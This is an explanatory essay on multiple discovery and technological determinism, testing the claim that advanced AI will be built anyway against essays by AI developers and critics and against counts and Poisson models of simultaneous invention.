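# Multiple discovery, technological determinism and whether advanced AI is inevitable

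## What the claim "someone will build it anyway" says

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups independently make the same discovery or invention. Sociologists and historians of science call each case a multiple. A discovery that only one person or group is known to have made is a singleton. Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, largely regardless of what individuals choose. Both ideas contribute to a familiar argument that if most inventions are multiples, then the inventor was merely first, and the world would have had the invention without them.

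People who build or fund advanced AI now make this argument about their own work. Advanced AI means systems that can do most of the intellectual work people do, including research. *Human Level AI Is Not Inevitable*, an Obsolete essay that disputes the argument, gives its common short version as the claim that artificial general intelligence is "just too useful not to build". If the argument is right, a developer who abstains gives up profit and influence with little effect on the world. If it is wrong, or right only in some weak sense, abstention or regulation could delay advanced AI by years or change what kind is built.

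### The argument from the history of technology

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). It argues that AI agents that fully substitute for human labour will come, and that people can choose only whether to hasten them or wait for others to do so. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers slow the water without changing where it ends up. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a commercial interest in this conclusion. They published the piece on the website of Mechanize, a company that works towards AI agents able to take over whole jobs, and the page ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

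Their argument starts from the dependence of each technology on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. These dependencies form a "tech tree", which in their view people discover rather than design. Taken alone, this step establishes only the order of inventions. It does not show that anyone will build a telescope once lenses exist, or how long that might take.

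Barnett and colleagues fill that gap with multiples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found how to make aluminium by electrolysis of aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain the next month. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who considered multiples the dominant pattern in science and singletons the leftover cases that needed explaining (how well the counts of multiples support him is a separate question). They infer that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, and they apply this to AI. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

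The GPT-4 example is weaker evidence than the others. OpenAI built the model within about two years of the hardware becoming available, but that doesn't show how long other developers would have taken without OpenAI.

Isolated societies have also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, European and Aztec civilisations had developed apart for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities on rectangular grids, a concept of zero, currency and a hereditary nobility. Writing arose on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt, bamboo in China and bark paper in Mesoamerica. Barnett and colleagues compare this with the similar camera-like eyes that evolved separately in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus, and they conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution. This is decent evidence that certain technologies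 turn up sooner or later, but poor evidence about when, since over 10,000 years a technology could arrive a thousand years late and still count as convergence.

Barnett and colleagues then turn to failed bans. Catholic monarchies of the 15th and 16th centuries tried to contain the printing press through licensing and censorship. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the effort collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues argue that bans fail when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage that nothing else supplies. This condition lets them exclude nuclear power, which has substitutes, and human cloning, whose benefits would take decades or longer to arrive. But in all three failed bans, the technology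 already existed and governments were trying to stop it from spreading. Smuggling a working design is much easier than producing the first one, so these cases are weaker evidence about whether people can refrain from building something that nobody has built yet.

In the last step, they argue that AI raises productivity almost everywhere because a machine can in principle perform any task, so a nation that declines it will fall far behind. They use the example of cleaning a room to argue against the hope that AI will assist workers without replacing them. A person with a vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a humanoid robot does not need the person, so a manufacturer can build a thousand robots and clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that companies that see this will win, and that nearly every job will be automated in the same way. Unlike the earlier steps, the step from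 "AI will exist" to "AI will replace workers" uses no historical evidence and rests wholly on an argument about what competition rewards.

Dario Amodei makes the same claim from inside the industry. He heads Anthropic, a frontier developer, meaning a company or state programme that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor". By powerful AI he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He wrote that "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on.

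### Four claims under one word

"Inevitable" covers at least four different claims in these texts. They need different evidence.

| Claim | Content | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Advanced AI will exist some day | Feasible, lucrative technologies that people left unbuilt for a very long time |
| Date | It will come at about a given date, whatever people choose | Decisions that moved an arrival by years |
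| Form | It will take a particular shape, such as agents that replace workers | Rival designs, any of which could have won |
| Replaceability | Removing any one actor changes little | A long wait after a discoverer died or lost contact with the field |

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done what an actor did if that actor had not, and how soon they would have done it.

The telephone, one of the examples in the Mechanize essay, is enough to distinguish the four. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for it. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice to the patent office of an invention still in progress) for an almost identical design. Gray's caveat would have existed without Bell, so Bell was highly replaceable as far as the device itself is concerned.

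Yet the two filings are not evidence that the telephone had to be invented in 1876. Both men drew on the same electrical knowledge, and if that knowledge had accumulated twenty years later, both would probably have filed later too. So the claim that an inventor is replaceable can be true even when the claim about the date is false.

The existence claim can also be true when Bell is not replaceable. Suppose Gray had never taken an interest and nobody else had come close before 1890 (an invented date). Without Bell, the telephone would still have arrived, but fourteen years later, and a customer of the 1880s would not have considered him replaceable.

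The question of form is a little harder, because Bell's and Gray's designs were so alike. But ownership of the telephone depended on very little. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth. Bell received the patent, and according to Barnett and colleagues the timing helped to decide whom people would remember as the inventor. Historians call an outcome contingent when it depends on events or choices that could easily have gone otherwise. The telephone's ownership was contingent in this sense, even though its invention was close to certain. When a technology's effects depend heavily on who controls it and on what terms, knowing that someone will build it may be less useful than knowing that its ownership is contingent.

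*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits 2024) describes advocates who tell companies and workers that they will fall behind unless they bring generative AI into their operations. Here "inevitable" refers to adoption. A school or firm can decline a product without affecting whether someone builds it, so doubting that adoption is inevitable gives no reason to doubt any of the four claims in the table.

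### Delay, and who would have to stop

Restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a feasible technology from which the decider could gain. Barnett and colleagues allow that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, but they write that bans and barriers "will only delay the inevitable". They also urge readers to accelerate automation, which makes sense only if the date can move. The essay therefore does not defend the strict claim that the date is fixed. That leaves the claim that the technology will exist, a claim about its form, and a looser claim that no delay lasts.

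The length of the delay therefore matters, and it is easy to overlook when people say "only", since two years and fifty years are both delays. Someone who thinks advanced AI is unavoidable can still think its timing is worth fighting over. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow down, and that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on making the models safe. This was a change from January, when he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He had then allowed only a slight moderation, in which controls on chips and chip-making equipment would hold back authoritarian states by a few years and democracies could use that lead to build with more care.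 His view on whether AI will be built changed much less. He still wrote in September that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or simply put it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for a slower pace and for laws to govern it. He also wrote that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that Anthropic could make the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. So in January he treated a single company as replaceable, and in November he treated his own as making a difference. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic's absence would not change whether or when AI arrives but would change how it arrives. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and Amodei weakens the first by conceding that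 a company in the lead "also accelerates the field". Part of that effect is spillover, the help that one developer's work gives to others through publication, copying, staff moves or proof that something can be done. If leading speeds up the field, a leader's absence would slow it, by an amount he does not estimate.

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, drew a similar line between pace and arrival. "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'," he wrote in September 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. On 30 November he called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and asked for limits on how far superintelligence may get ahead of people. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the same day Anthropic disclosed it was delaying the pretraining of its next model, the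 first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. A company can delay its own model, but whether that delays advanced AI for the world depends on how close other companies are and whether they wait too.

The strongest disagreement with Amodei is over whether governments can stop together. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a hard attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume, slowly, only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore accepts a version of the replaceability claim for the United States acting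 alone.

A replaceability claim is therefore incomplete until it specifies who stops. It can be true of a company, less true of a country and false of all the builders at once. It can also be circular. If five developers each continue because they expect the other four to continue, each is right because the other four believe the same thing. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a more general version of this point from the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that technology may not drive history, but the belief of influential people that it does "has real consequences". No single developer can break the circle by ceasing to believe, but an agreement among all five might. Evidence that past inventors were individually replaceable has no direct bearing on whether such an agreement could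 work, because hardly any of them were trying to agree.

### Questions for judging the claim

Testing the claim "someone will build it anyway" requires answering these questions, roughly in this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. What is "it", and which claim is on the table? AI that does every job, including cleaning rooms, is a larger thing than AI that does research, and existence, date, form and replaceability each need their own evidence.
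2. How common are multiples, and how many of the people in them really worked independently?
3. If multiples are common, how likely is it that a given invention had a replacement on the way, and how far behind was the replacement?
4. How long did the world wait in cases where a discoverer dropped out, or where distance or secrecy kept a group from learning what others knew?
5. Does technology follow a path of its own, or do buyers, firms and states choose among several workable paths?
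6. Which feasible and wanted technologies have people left unbuilt, for how long, and what made the restraint last or fail?
7. Which of those cases does advanced AI resemble in its number of builders, its cost, the size of the prize and the ease with which outsiders can see who is building?
8. Given all that, how many months or years would one developer's abstention add, and would the AI that then arrived be any different?

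## Counting simultaneous inventions

Barnett and colleagues base their case on a few famous pairs of simultaneous discoveries and on Merton's view that such pairs are the norm in science. Researchers have tested that view by counting in two ways. Some collected every multiple they could find, while others took a whole field and checked how often two groups reached the same result. The rates range from about 0.02% to 55%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

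### The lists

In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. They took most of their cases from published histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, physics, physiology and other fields, so the list leans towards science. It includes Neptune, calculus, oxygen and natural selection. Only thirteen entries are classed as mechanical inventions, including the sewing machine, the steamboat and the typewriter, though electrical devices such as the telegraph and the telephone appear elsewhere.

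Ogburn and Thomas were strict about admitting some cases and loose about others. They left out the circulation of the blood because the work of Andrea Cesalpino (1571) and William Harvey (1616) seemed to them too different. But they kept the basic principle of hydrostatics, which they credited to Archimedes and to Simon Stevin in 1608, some eighteen centuries apart. They also kept the telescope and the microscope, marked "claimed by" to warn that historians still disagreed about who had done what. Ogburn wrote that the aim was to show how widespread multiples were, not to find a complete total.

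Merton's *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) used a larger collection, which Brian Potter's 2025 essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* puts at 261 examples. Merton drew a much stronger conclusion from his cases than Ogburn had. He argued that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons, and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work).

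He reasons that a researcher who learns that someone else has solved a problem usually drops it, so the record has one discoverer where there might have been two. In "Convergence", a chapter of *What Technology Wants*, Kevin Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who saw several authors following the same line as his own and went off to investigate something else. By contrast, Henry Cavendish's papers contain many discoveries that he never announced. They remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

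The Cavendish case is good evidence that some singletons would have become multiples if the first discoverer had kept quiet. Merton's claim about all discoveries goes much further, and it is hard to see what could count against it, since anyone can describe any singleton as a multiple that an announcement cut short. Ogburn had used similar reasoning to dismiss a possible list of inventions that had occurred only once, arguing that nobody has reason to reinvent something already widely known. That is fair, but it means that counting singletons can't settle the matter. Testing Merton's claim would require finding out what other people were working on before the first result came out.

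### Why a list gives no rate

The rate of multiple discovery is the number of multiples divided by the total number of discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples but had no total. The rate would be about one half if the same centuries produced 300 discoveries of similar standing, and about half of one per cent if they produced 30,000. Both totals are hypothetical, and choosing between them would require agreement on what counts as a single discovery. Counting every patent would make the total very large, since the United States alone granted 26,499 patents in 1900.

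Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that all lists of simultaneous inventions show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because the compilers never surveyed the full population of ideas. The selection also isn't random, since a compiler who reads histories of science will find the cases that historians thought worth telling, and a dispute over priority makes a good story.

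The lists also leave out the people who tried and failed. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton in support of inevitability, but he qualified the idea heavily in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that the inevitability of a discovery "holds only under certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians ordinarily know only of the scientists who succeeded. If two hundred people worked on a problem and two solved it, the multiple is evidence about a very crowded field, whereas if only those two worked on it, the problem was probably easy once somebody looked. Merton wanted to know how many scientists, and how good, must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. He warned that if funders cut that number to one or a few to avoid "wasteful duplication", a discovery might become anything but inevitable, at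 least for a while.

### Samples with a denominator

At least six later attempts to count simultaneous inventions give a total. Clancy's review covers five, and Potter made the sixth because he was dissatisfied with how much the others varied.

| Sample | What it covers | What counts as a multiple | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, spring 1966 | Survey of 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology | A scientist's report that someone else got there first | 63% at least once in their career; 1.2% on their current project |
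| Hill and Stein, 1999–2017 | Almost all protein structures that biologists worked out | Two teams independently working on closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and colleagues, 2007–2011 | 3,488 new technical words in evolutionary medicine | More than one paper introducing the word in the same year | 197 words, or 5.6% |
| Bikard | 29.3 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research | Two papers that later authors often cite side by side | 10,927 pairs, or under 0.04% |
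| Patent interferences, 1998–2014 | 6.3 million successful US patent applications | An official decision about who invented first | 1,329 decisions, or about 0.02% |
| Potter, 1800–1970 | About 190 major inventions | A separate workable description, serious attempt or success | 105 inventions, or 55%; 72 with successes or near-successes, or 38% |

In Warren Hagstrom's survey, 63% of scientists reported having been beaten to a result at least once in their career, and 1.2% reported this for their current, unfinished project. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their current project, and so doubles the 1.2% to get a rate of about 2.5% per project. That rate is reasonably consistent with the career figure. A scientist who ran forty projects (an invented number), each with a 2.5% chance of being beaten to the result, would have about a 64% chance of this happening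 at least once.

Kelly reports the same survey differently, with 1,718 scientists, of whom 46% had lost out once or twice and 16% three or more times. Clancy takes the 16% to be everyone who lost out more than once. In both accounts, slightly more than 60% had lost out at least once. Kelly also describes Jerry Gaston's survey of 203 high-energy physicists in Britain, in which 38% said they had lost out once and 26% more than once. All these figures depend on scientists' own judgments of whether a rival's result was the same as theirs.

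Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data on work in progress. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they normally deposit a finished model in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until publication. Two teams that finish similar work therefore leave two records, even if one loses the race to publish. This makes the 2.9% figure the closest thing in the table to a test of Merton's claim that most singletons are multiples cut short, and it doesn't support the claim. The test is imperfect, though, because a team that heard about a rival and gave up halfway would leave no deposit, and those are the cases Merton had in mind.

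Painter and colleagues looked for ideas that evolutionary medicine had borrowed from other fields. They built a dictionary of the technical words that had appeared in the field between 1991 and 2006, then searched later papers for new ones, keeping only words that appeared again in a later year. They treated two papers introducing the same word in the same year as a sign that two people had independently seen a use for a concept from another field. Clancy thinks the resulting estimate of 5.6% is too high, because one author may have written both papers, and he guesses that 2–3% is closer to the truth.

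Michaël Bikard infers that two papers report the same finding when later papers repeatedly cite them next to each other inside the same brackets. The pairs he found also resemble each other in wording and often appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way editors acknowledge a shared discovery. The method is good at finding twins but poor at estimating how common they are, because a pair can qualify only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three papers citing both are available in full text. Clancy concludes that the true rate is well below 3% as long as at least one paper in a hundred could qualify. That threshold is somewhat too low, because if exactly one in a hundred could qualify, the 10,927 pairs would be about 3.7% of the eligible papers.

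The patent figure is based on disputes over who invented first. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else had applied first. When two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy gets only about 0.02% even though he counts every one as a true multiple, including the 3.5% in which the office ruled that there had been no interference and others that the parties settled before anyone established the facts.

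Potter started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which lists only inventions with a profound and lasting effect, and kept those from 1800 to 1970. He then searched the history of each one for three kinds of rival. The first was an earlier description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, such as Julius Lillienfeld's 1926 patent on a transistor-like device, which he probably never built. The second was a serious attempt that took a workable approach but failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. The third was a rival success or near-success, such as Joseph Swan's light bulb. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate of rivals between 1800 and 1970, and little difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

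### Why the rates differ so much

Problems that many people recognise as important attract more researchers. Hill and Stein tested this by predicting how many citations each protein's structure would bring, using only facts available before anyone began work, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with more predicted citations drew many more teams, and the most popular cluster of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Because the predictions use only earlier information, the extra attention that a famous race brings can't explain the pattern. Clancy finds the same tendency, with weaker data, among the scientists in Hagstrom's survey and among patents. Potter's sample includes only inventions that turned out to matter, whereas the patent sample also includes minor improvements to things like hinges and circuits.

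Different definitions of "the same invention" explain another part of the gap. An interference required two groups to claim substantially the same thing in legal language. Potter also counts ideas that existed only on paper and failed attempts that took the right approach. His rate drops from 55% to 38% when he counts only successes and near-successes. A stricter rule, requiring both devices to work and have the same design, would lower it further.

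The time allowed between inventions also differs. Painter and colleagues required both papers to appear in the same year, and an interference required competing applications that the office could compare. Potter sets no fixed limit. Twenty-two years passed between Lillienfeld's patent and the one that Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, sought for the transistor in 1948. Francisco Salvá proposed an electrical telegraph in 1804, and Samuel Morse began his work in 1832, apparently unaware of Salvá's proposal or the attempts that followed it. The gap can be uncertain even in a standard example. Barnett and colleagues put the first runs of von Ohain's and Whittle's jet engines one month apart in 1937, while Potter dates them to 1938 and 1939.

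Using a longer window, Clancy separately estimates that 8% of patents were reinvented over about a decade. The estimate starts with Cotropia and Schwartz's study of 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later cited about 14% of these when rejecting applications filed between 2008 and 2017 for lack of novelty. But a rejection may concern only one claim, and the applicant may fix it. In data on other applications, examiners rejected 56% for lack of novelty at some stage, and 32% never became patents, for whatever reason. If every one of those failures came from lack of novelty, about 57% of the rejections ended the application (32 divided by 56). Multiplying 14% by 57% gives 8%.

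The 8% figure is four hundred times the 0.02% interference figure, from the same patent office. Potter describes the 0.02% as a yearly rate, which makes the two look more comparable than they are, but it is the share of applications that ended in an interference decision. The 8% is also uncertain. It could be too high, because some of the later applicants may have known about the earlier patent and tried to get a copy past the examiner, or too low, because many people who would have reinvented something probably searched the records, found it and stopped. Clancy hesitates to put much weight on the number.

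Fame also raises Potter's rate for a reason unrelated to importance, because historians study famous inventions more closely. A historian who spends years on the mechanical reaper will find the more than thirty attempts that people made in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. Potter acknowledges that a matching sample of less prominent inventions would be hard to assemble, because people mostly don't write about them. So some of the difference between 55% and 3% comes from how hard people looked, and there is no obvious way to tell how much.

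For these reasons, all three numbers can be right. Probably only a few per cent of papers and patents, or fewer, had a close rival at the time. For most inventions that made history, somebody else was working on something similar. The higher rate would be misleading for ordinary research, as would the lower one for a goal that everyone in a field already regards as a great prize.

Clancy suspects that progress is fragile for ideas that only looked important afterwards, since few people work on them beforehand. Potter replies that his list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and that the overall rate of simultaneous invention is still high. He admits that this is weak evidence unless someone separates these inventions from the rest and compares the two groups, which he expects would be very difficult.

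### Were they the same invention?

Critics of the lists have argued that many of the inventions grouped together share little more than a name. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in the 1960s that Ogburn and Thomas had confused a class of inventions with a single invention. The historian Edward Constant developed the point in 1978, using steam turbines and the Pelton water wheel to show how diverse the machines under one heading were. Potter's sample includes the steam turbine as a multiple because Gustaf de Laval built one in 1882 and Charles Parsons built one in 1884, though Potter notes that they were different types. De Laval's drove a single wheel with jets of steam, while Parsons's passed the steam through a long series of wheels. The steam turbine as a class is therefore a multiple, but Parsons's design alone may be a singleton.

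Simultaneous discoveries can also differ in mathematics and physics, where one might expect identical answers. Newton and Leibniz used different methods in their versions of calculus, and mathematicians needed time to reconcile them. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted where Neptune was, but they calculated different orbits that happened to coincide in 1846. Kelly's most detailed example is the four-factor formula, which physicists used to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction could sustain itself. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams, kept apart by war and secrecy, each arrived at the formula using different notation and assumptions. Four of them treated it as mere theory and largely ignored it. Counting six discoverers is correct in one sense, but only two teams built the formula into their experiments.

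Kelly responds by separating the general idea of an invention from its particular form. He cites a history by Friedel, Israel and Finn that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, with different filaments, wires and voltages. Kelly considers the electric light bulb inevitable, but not a coil of tungsten in an oval glass bulb. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the count depend on how generally we describe the invention. Almost any glowing wire counts as an "electric light", but most of the 23 inventors would not count as having made "a bulb that a household could afford and use for months", because, as Potter notes, many early bulbs worked but were impractical. A high count under a general description supports the claim that something of the kind would exist, but gives much less support to claims about its form or about when people would have had a version worth using.

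A more useful test would be whether the rival version could have done the same job. Swan's bulb alone would still have given the world electric light, but Lilienfeld's patent alone would not have led to a working transistor, because the materials to build one almost certainly didn't exist. Potter agrees that Lilienfeld deserves no credit as a co-inventor. He includes the patent as evidence that someone else would have had the idea, which is reasonable as long as nobody reads the 55% as the share of inventions for which a finished substitute was available.

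### Were the inventors independent?

If one inventor learned from another, two names on a list may represent only one independent discovery. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to make rubber durable by vulcanising it, but Hancock apparently started only after he got a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Peter Durand seems simply to have taken out an English patent on Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Potter tried to exclude cases like these, but for many others he had to rely on historians' word that the inventors worked separately, which he says he generally accepted without investigating deeply.

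If Hancock copied Goodyear, then Hancock's work is not evidence that the world would have had vulcanised rubber without Goodyear. But Goodyear would still have done his work if Hancock had never lived. So one inventor counts as a replacement for another if the first would have succeeded even if the second had never worked on the problem, and this may be true of one member of a pair but not the other.

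Accounts of the telephone's invention disagree about who reached the patent office first. Barnett and colleagues say Bell did, as does Potter, but Kelly says Gray was three hours ahead. The filings led to accusations of espionage, plagiarism and bribery, and *The determinants of parallel invention* (Kang and Bekkers, 2022) cites several works that dispute whether the two inventions were independent. If Bell took something from Gray, Gray could still have invented the telephone without Bell, but Bell's work is no longer evidence that someone else could have invented it without Gray. Kelly adds that at least three other people had made working models years earlier. If they had no help from either man, the argument that the telephone would have been invented anyway doesn't have to depend on what happened at the patent office.

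Inventors also influence each other in less visible ways than outright copying. Kang and Bekkers studied engineers who wrote mobile telephone standards together, and whose attendance lists and patents left an unusually complete record. They followed 77 meetings of one working group between 1999 and 2010, with 939 participants from 53 firms, and looked for similar patents from different companies. Firms that had received the same technical information after a meeting were more likely to produce similar inventions. When the inventors had attended the same meeting, the likelihood rose by up to about five times, to around 2.3% at most. Apparently parallel inventions can therefore come from people talking to each other, though these engineers had gathered to agree on a common standard, so the size of the effect may not carry over to rivals who keep their work secret.

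Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Neither needed the other to read Malthus, so the common source doesn't weaken the case that either could have replaced the other. The case is weaker when the shared source is itself one of the competitors. If one of ten laboratories publishes a method and the others follow it, all ten may reach the next result within a year, and a historian could reasonably record a tenfold multiple. Without that laboratory, the others might not have been close. Multiples therefore need particular care in fields where people publish and change employers quickly.

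Merton has a partial answer to these objections. He argued that a great scientist is equivalent to "a considerable array" of lesser ones, so many people's work would eventually produce a genius's discoveries. On this view, several inventors could each supply a part, and the differences that Schmookler and Constant found would not show that the original inventor was irreplaceable. Merton's main evidence was that scientists of undeniable genius had taken part in many multiples. Kelly reports a count by the psychologist Dean Simonton that fits this, with Lord Kelvin alone involved in 30.

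Merton also thought that a second discovery could be useful, because scientists may overlook a result when it first appears and each independent discoverer gives them another chance to notice it. Gregor Mendel presented his work on heredity in 1865 and published it in 1866, but it became part of biology only after three botanists reached similar results in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas list this as a multiple with four names, but it can also be read as a case where the first discovery had little effect for thirty-five years.

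## From the count to the chance of a replacement

A list of multiples contains only discoveries that at least two people made. To estimate the chance that a given discoverer had a replacement, one also needs to know how many discoveries only one person made and how many nobody made. No list can include the latter. Several researchers have therefore used a model of pure chance to estimate the missing numbers from the recorded ones.

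### The Poisson model

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed the model in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). In it, 1,000 seekers each make one of 1,000 possible discoveries, chosen at random and without knowing what the others have chosen. The chance that a particular seeker misses a particular discovery is 999 in 1,000. The chance that all 1,000 miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368. So about 368 discoveries go unmade, even though there are enough seekers to make every one.

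A discovery is a singleton if one seeker chooses it and the other 999 all miss it. For any given seeker, the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by the chance that 999 seekers all miss. Multiplying that by the 1,000 seekers who could be the only maker gives about 0.368 again, so there are about 368 singletons. The remaining 264 or so discoveries are multiples, of which about 184 have two makers, 61 have three, 15 have four and 4 have five or more.

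The general formula is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent and individually unlikely events coincide:

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

Here P(k) is the share of discoveries that exactly k people make, and m is the average number of makers per discovery. m equals the number of seekers times each seeker's chance of making a given discovery, which in Price's example is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. The constant e is about 2.718, and e⁻ᵐ is the chance that nobody makes a given discovery. The term mᵏ makes large groups of makers more common when there are more seekers. The term k! means 1 × 2 × ... × k, and dividing by it avoids counting the same group repeatedly, since "Bell and Gray" is the same pair as "Gray and Bell".

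In Price's example, people make 632 discoveries, and 42% of these are multiples. Of the 1,000 seekers, 632 (63%) make a discovery that someone else also makes. But 37% of the possible discoveries go unmade, even though a sociologist who interviewed all the seekers might reasonably conclude that discovery was close to inevitable.

The 42% and the 63% differ because a discovery with two makers counts once among discoveries but twice among discoverers. Someone who picks a discovery from a history book has a 42% chance of picking one with a second maker. But if one particular discoverer had not taken part, there is a 63% chance that somebody else would have made the same discovery, because each of the other 999 seekers still had a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. The second figure, which is 1 − e⁻ᵐ in the formula, is the relevant one for the claim that "someone will build it anyway".

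This lets us convert the rates from complete samples into chances of replacement. In the model, the share of finished discoveries that are singletons is m / (eᵐ − 1), so we can calculate m from a study that reports this share.

| Sample | Share that were multiples | Implied m | Chance that a discoverer had no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures (Hill and Stein) | 2.9% | 0.06 | 94% |
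| Major inventions, successes and near-successes only (Potter) | 38% | 0.89 | 41% |
| Major inventions, any serious rival (Potter) | 55% | 1.43 | 24% |

These are rough figures. The last row includes rivals who failed or only described the idea, so 24% is too low if a replacement has to work. The first row covers only rivals working at about the same time, not anyone who might have come along ten years later. All three rows are also based on the false assumption that every discovery in the sample was equally popular.

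Simonton describes his tests of the model in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers. In 1978 he found that it could predict almost all the variation in the collections of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that many possible discoveries must have failed completely, and that scientific and technical advance is therefore "to a large measure indeterminate". He thought luck mattered so much that the theory of great geniuses was no better supported than social determinism. In 1979 he used 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations: chance, genius and the zeitgeist, meaning the social and intellectual conditions of the time. He looked at how many multiples had two, three or more discoverers, and at whether eminent scientists took part in more multiples or more often came first. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist.

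If chance accounts for the pattern, singletons don't need the special explanation that Merton asked for, because many would occur even if nobody communicated. Multiples don't need one either. Under the model, we would expect both from many people trying independently, and neither is evidence that a particular discovery was bound to happen.

### What Merton's list implies

The usual breakdown of Merton's 1961 collection is 179 doublets (discoveries with two discoverers), 51 triplets, 17 quadruplets and 6 quintuplets. The total is 261 according to Potter and 264 according to *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), so either eight or eleven cases had six or more discoverers.

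We can estimate m from this list without knowing how many singletons or unmade discoveries there were. Under the Poisson formula, m equals (k + 1) × P(k + 1) / P(k), so the unknown total cancels out when we compare two neighbouring groups. Doublets and triplets give 3 × 51 / 179, or about 0.85. Triplets and quadruplets give 4 × 17 / 51, or about 1.33, and quadruplets and quintuplets give 5 × 6 / 17, or about 1.76.

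If every discovery had attracted the same amount of attention, these three estimates would be about equal. The last depends on only six quintuplets, so it could easily be far off, but the cases with six or more makers point the same way. The table compares Merton's list with Price's example and with a Poisson model that exactly matches the numbers of doublets and triplets (m = 0.85, with 1,152 possible discoveries).

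| Independent makers | Merton's list | Price's example, m = 1 | Fitted model, m = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 368 | 490 |
| One | Unknown | 368 | 419 |
| Two | 179 | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| Five | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Six or more | 8 or 11 | 1 | 0.3 |

The fitted model is close for small groups, which explains why Simonton found that it predicted most of the variation. But it predicts less than one case with six or more makers, and Merton had at least eight such cases.

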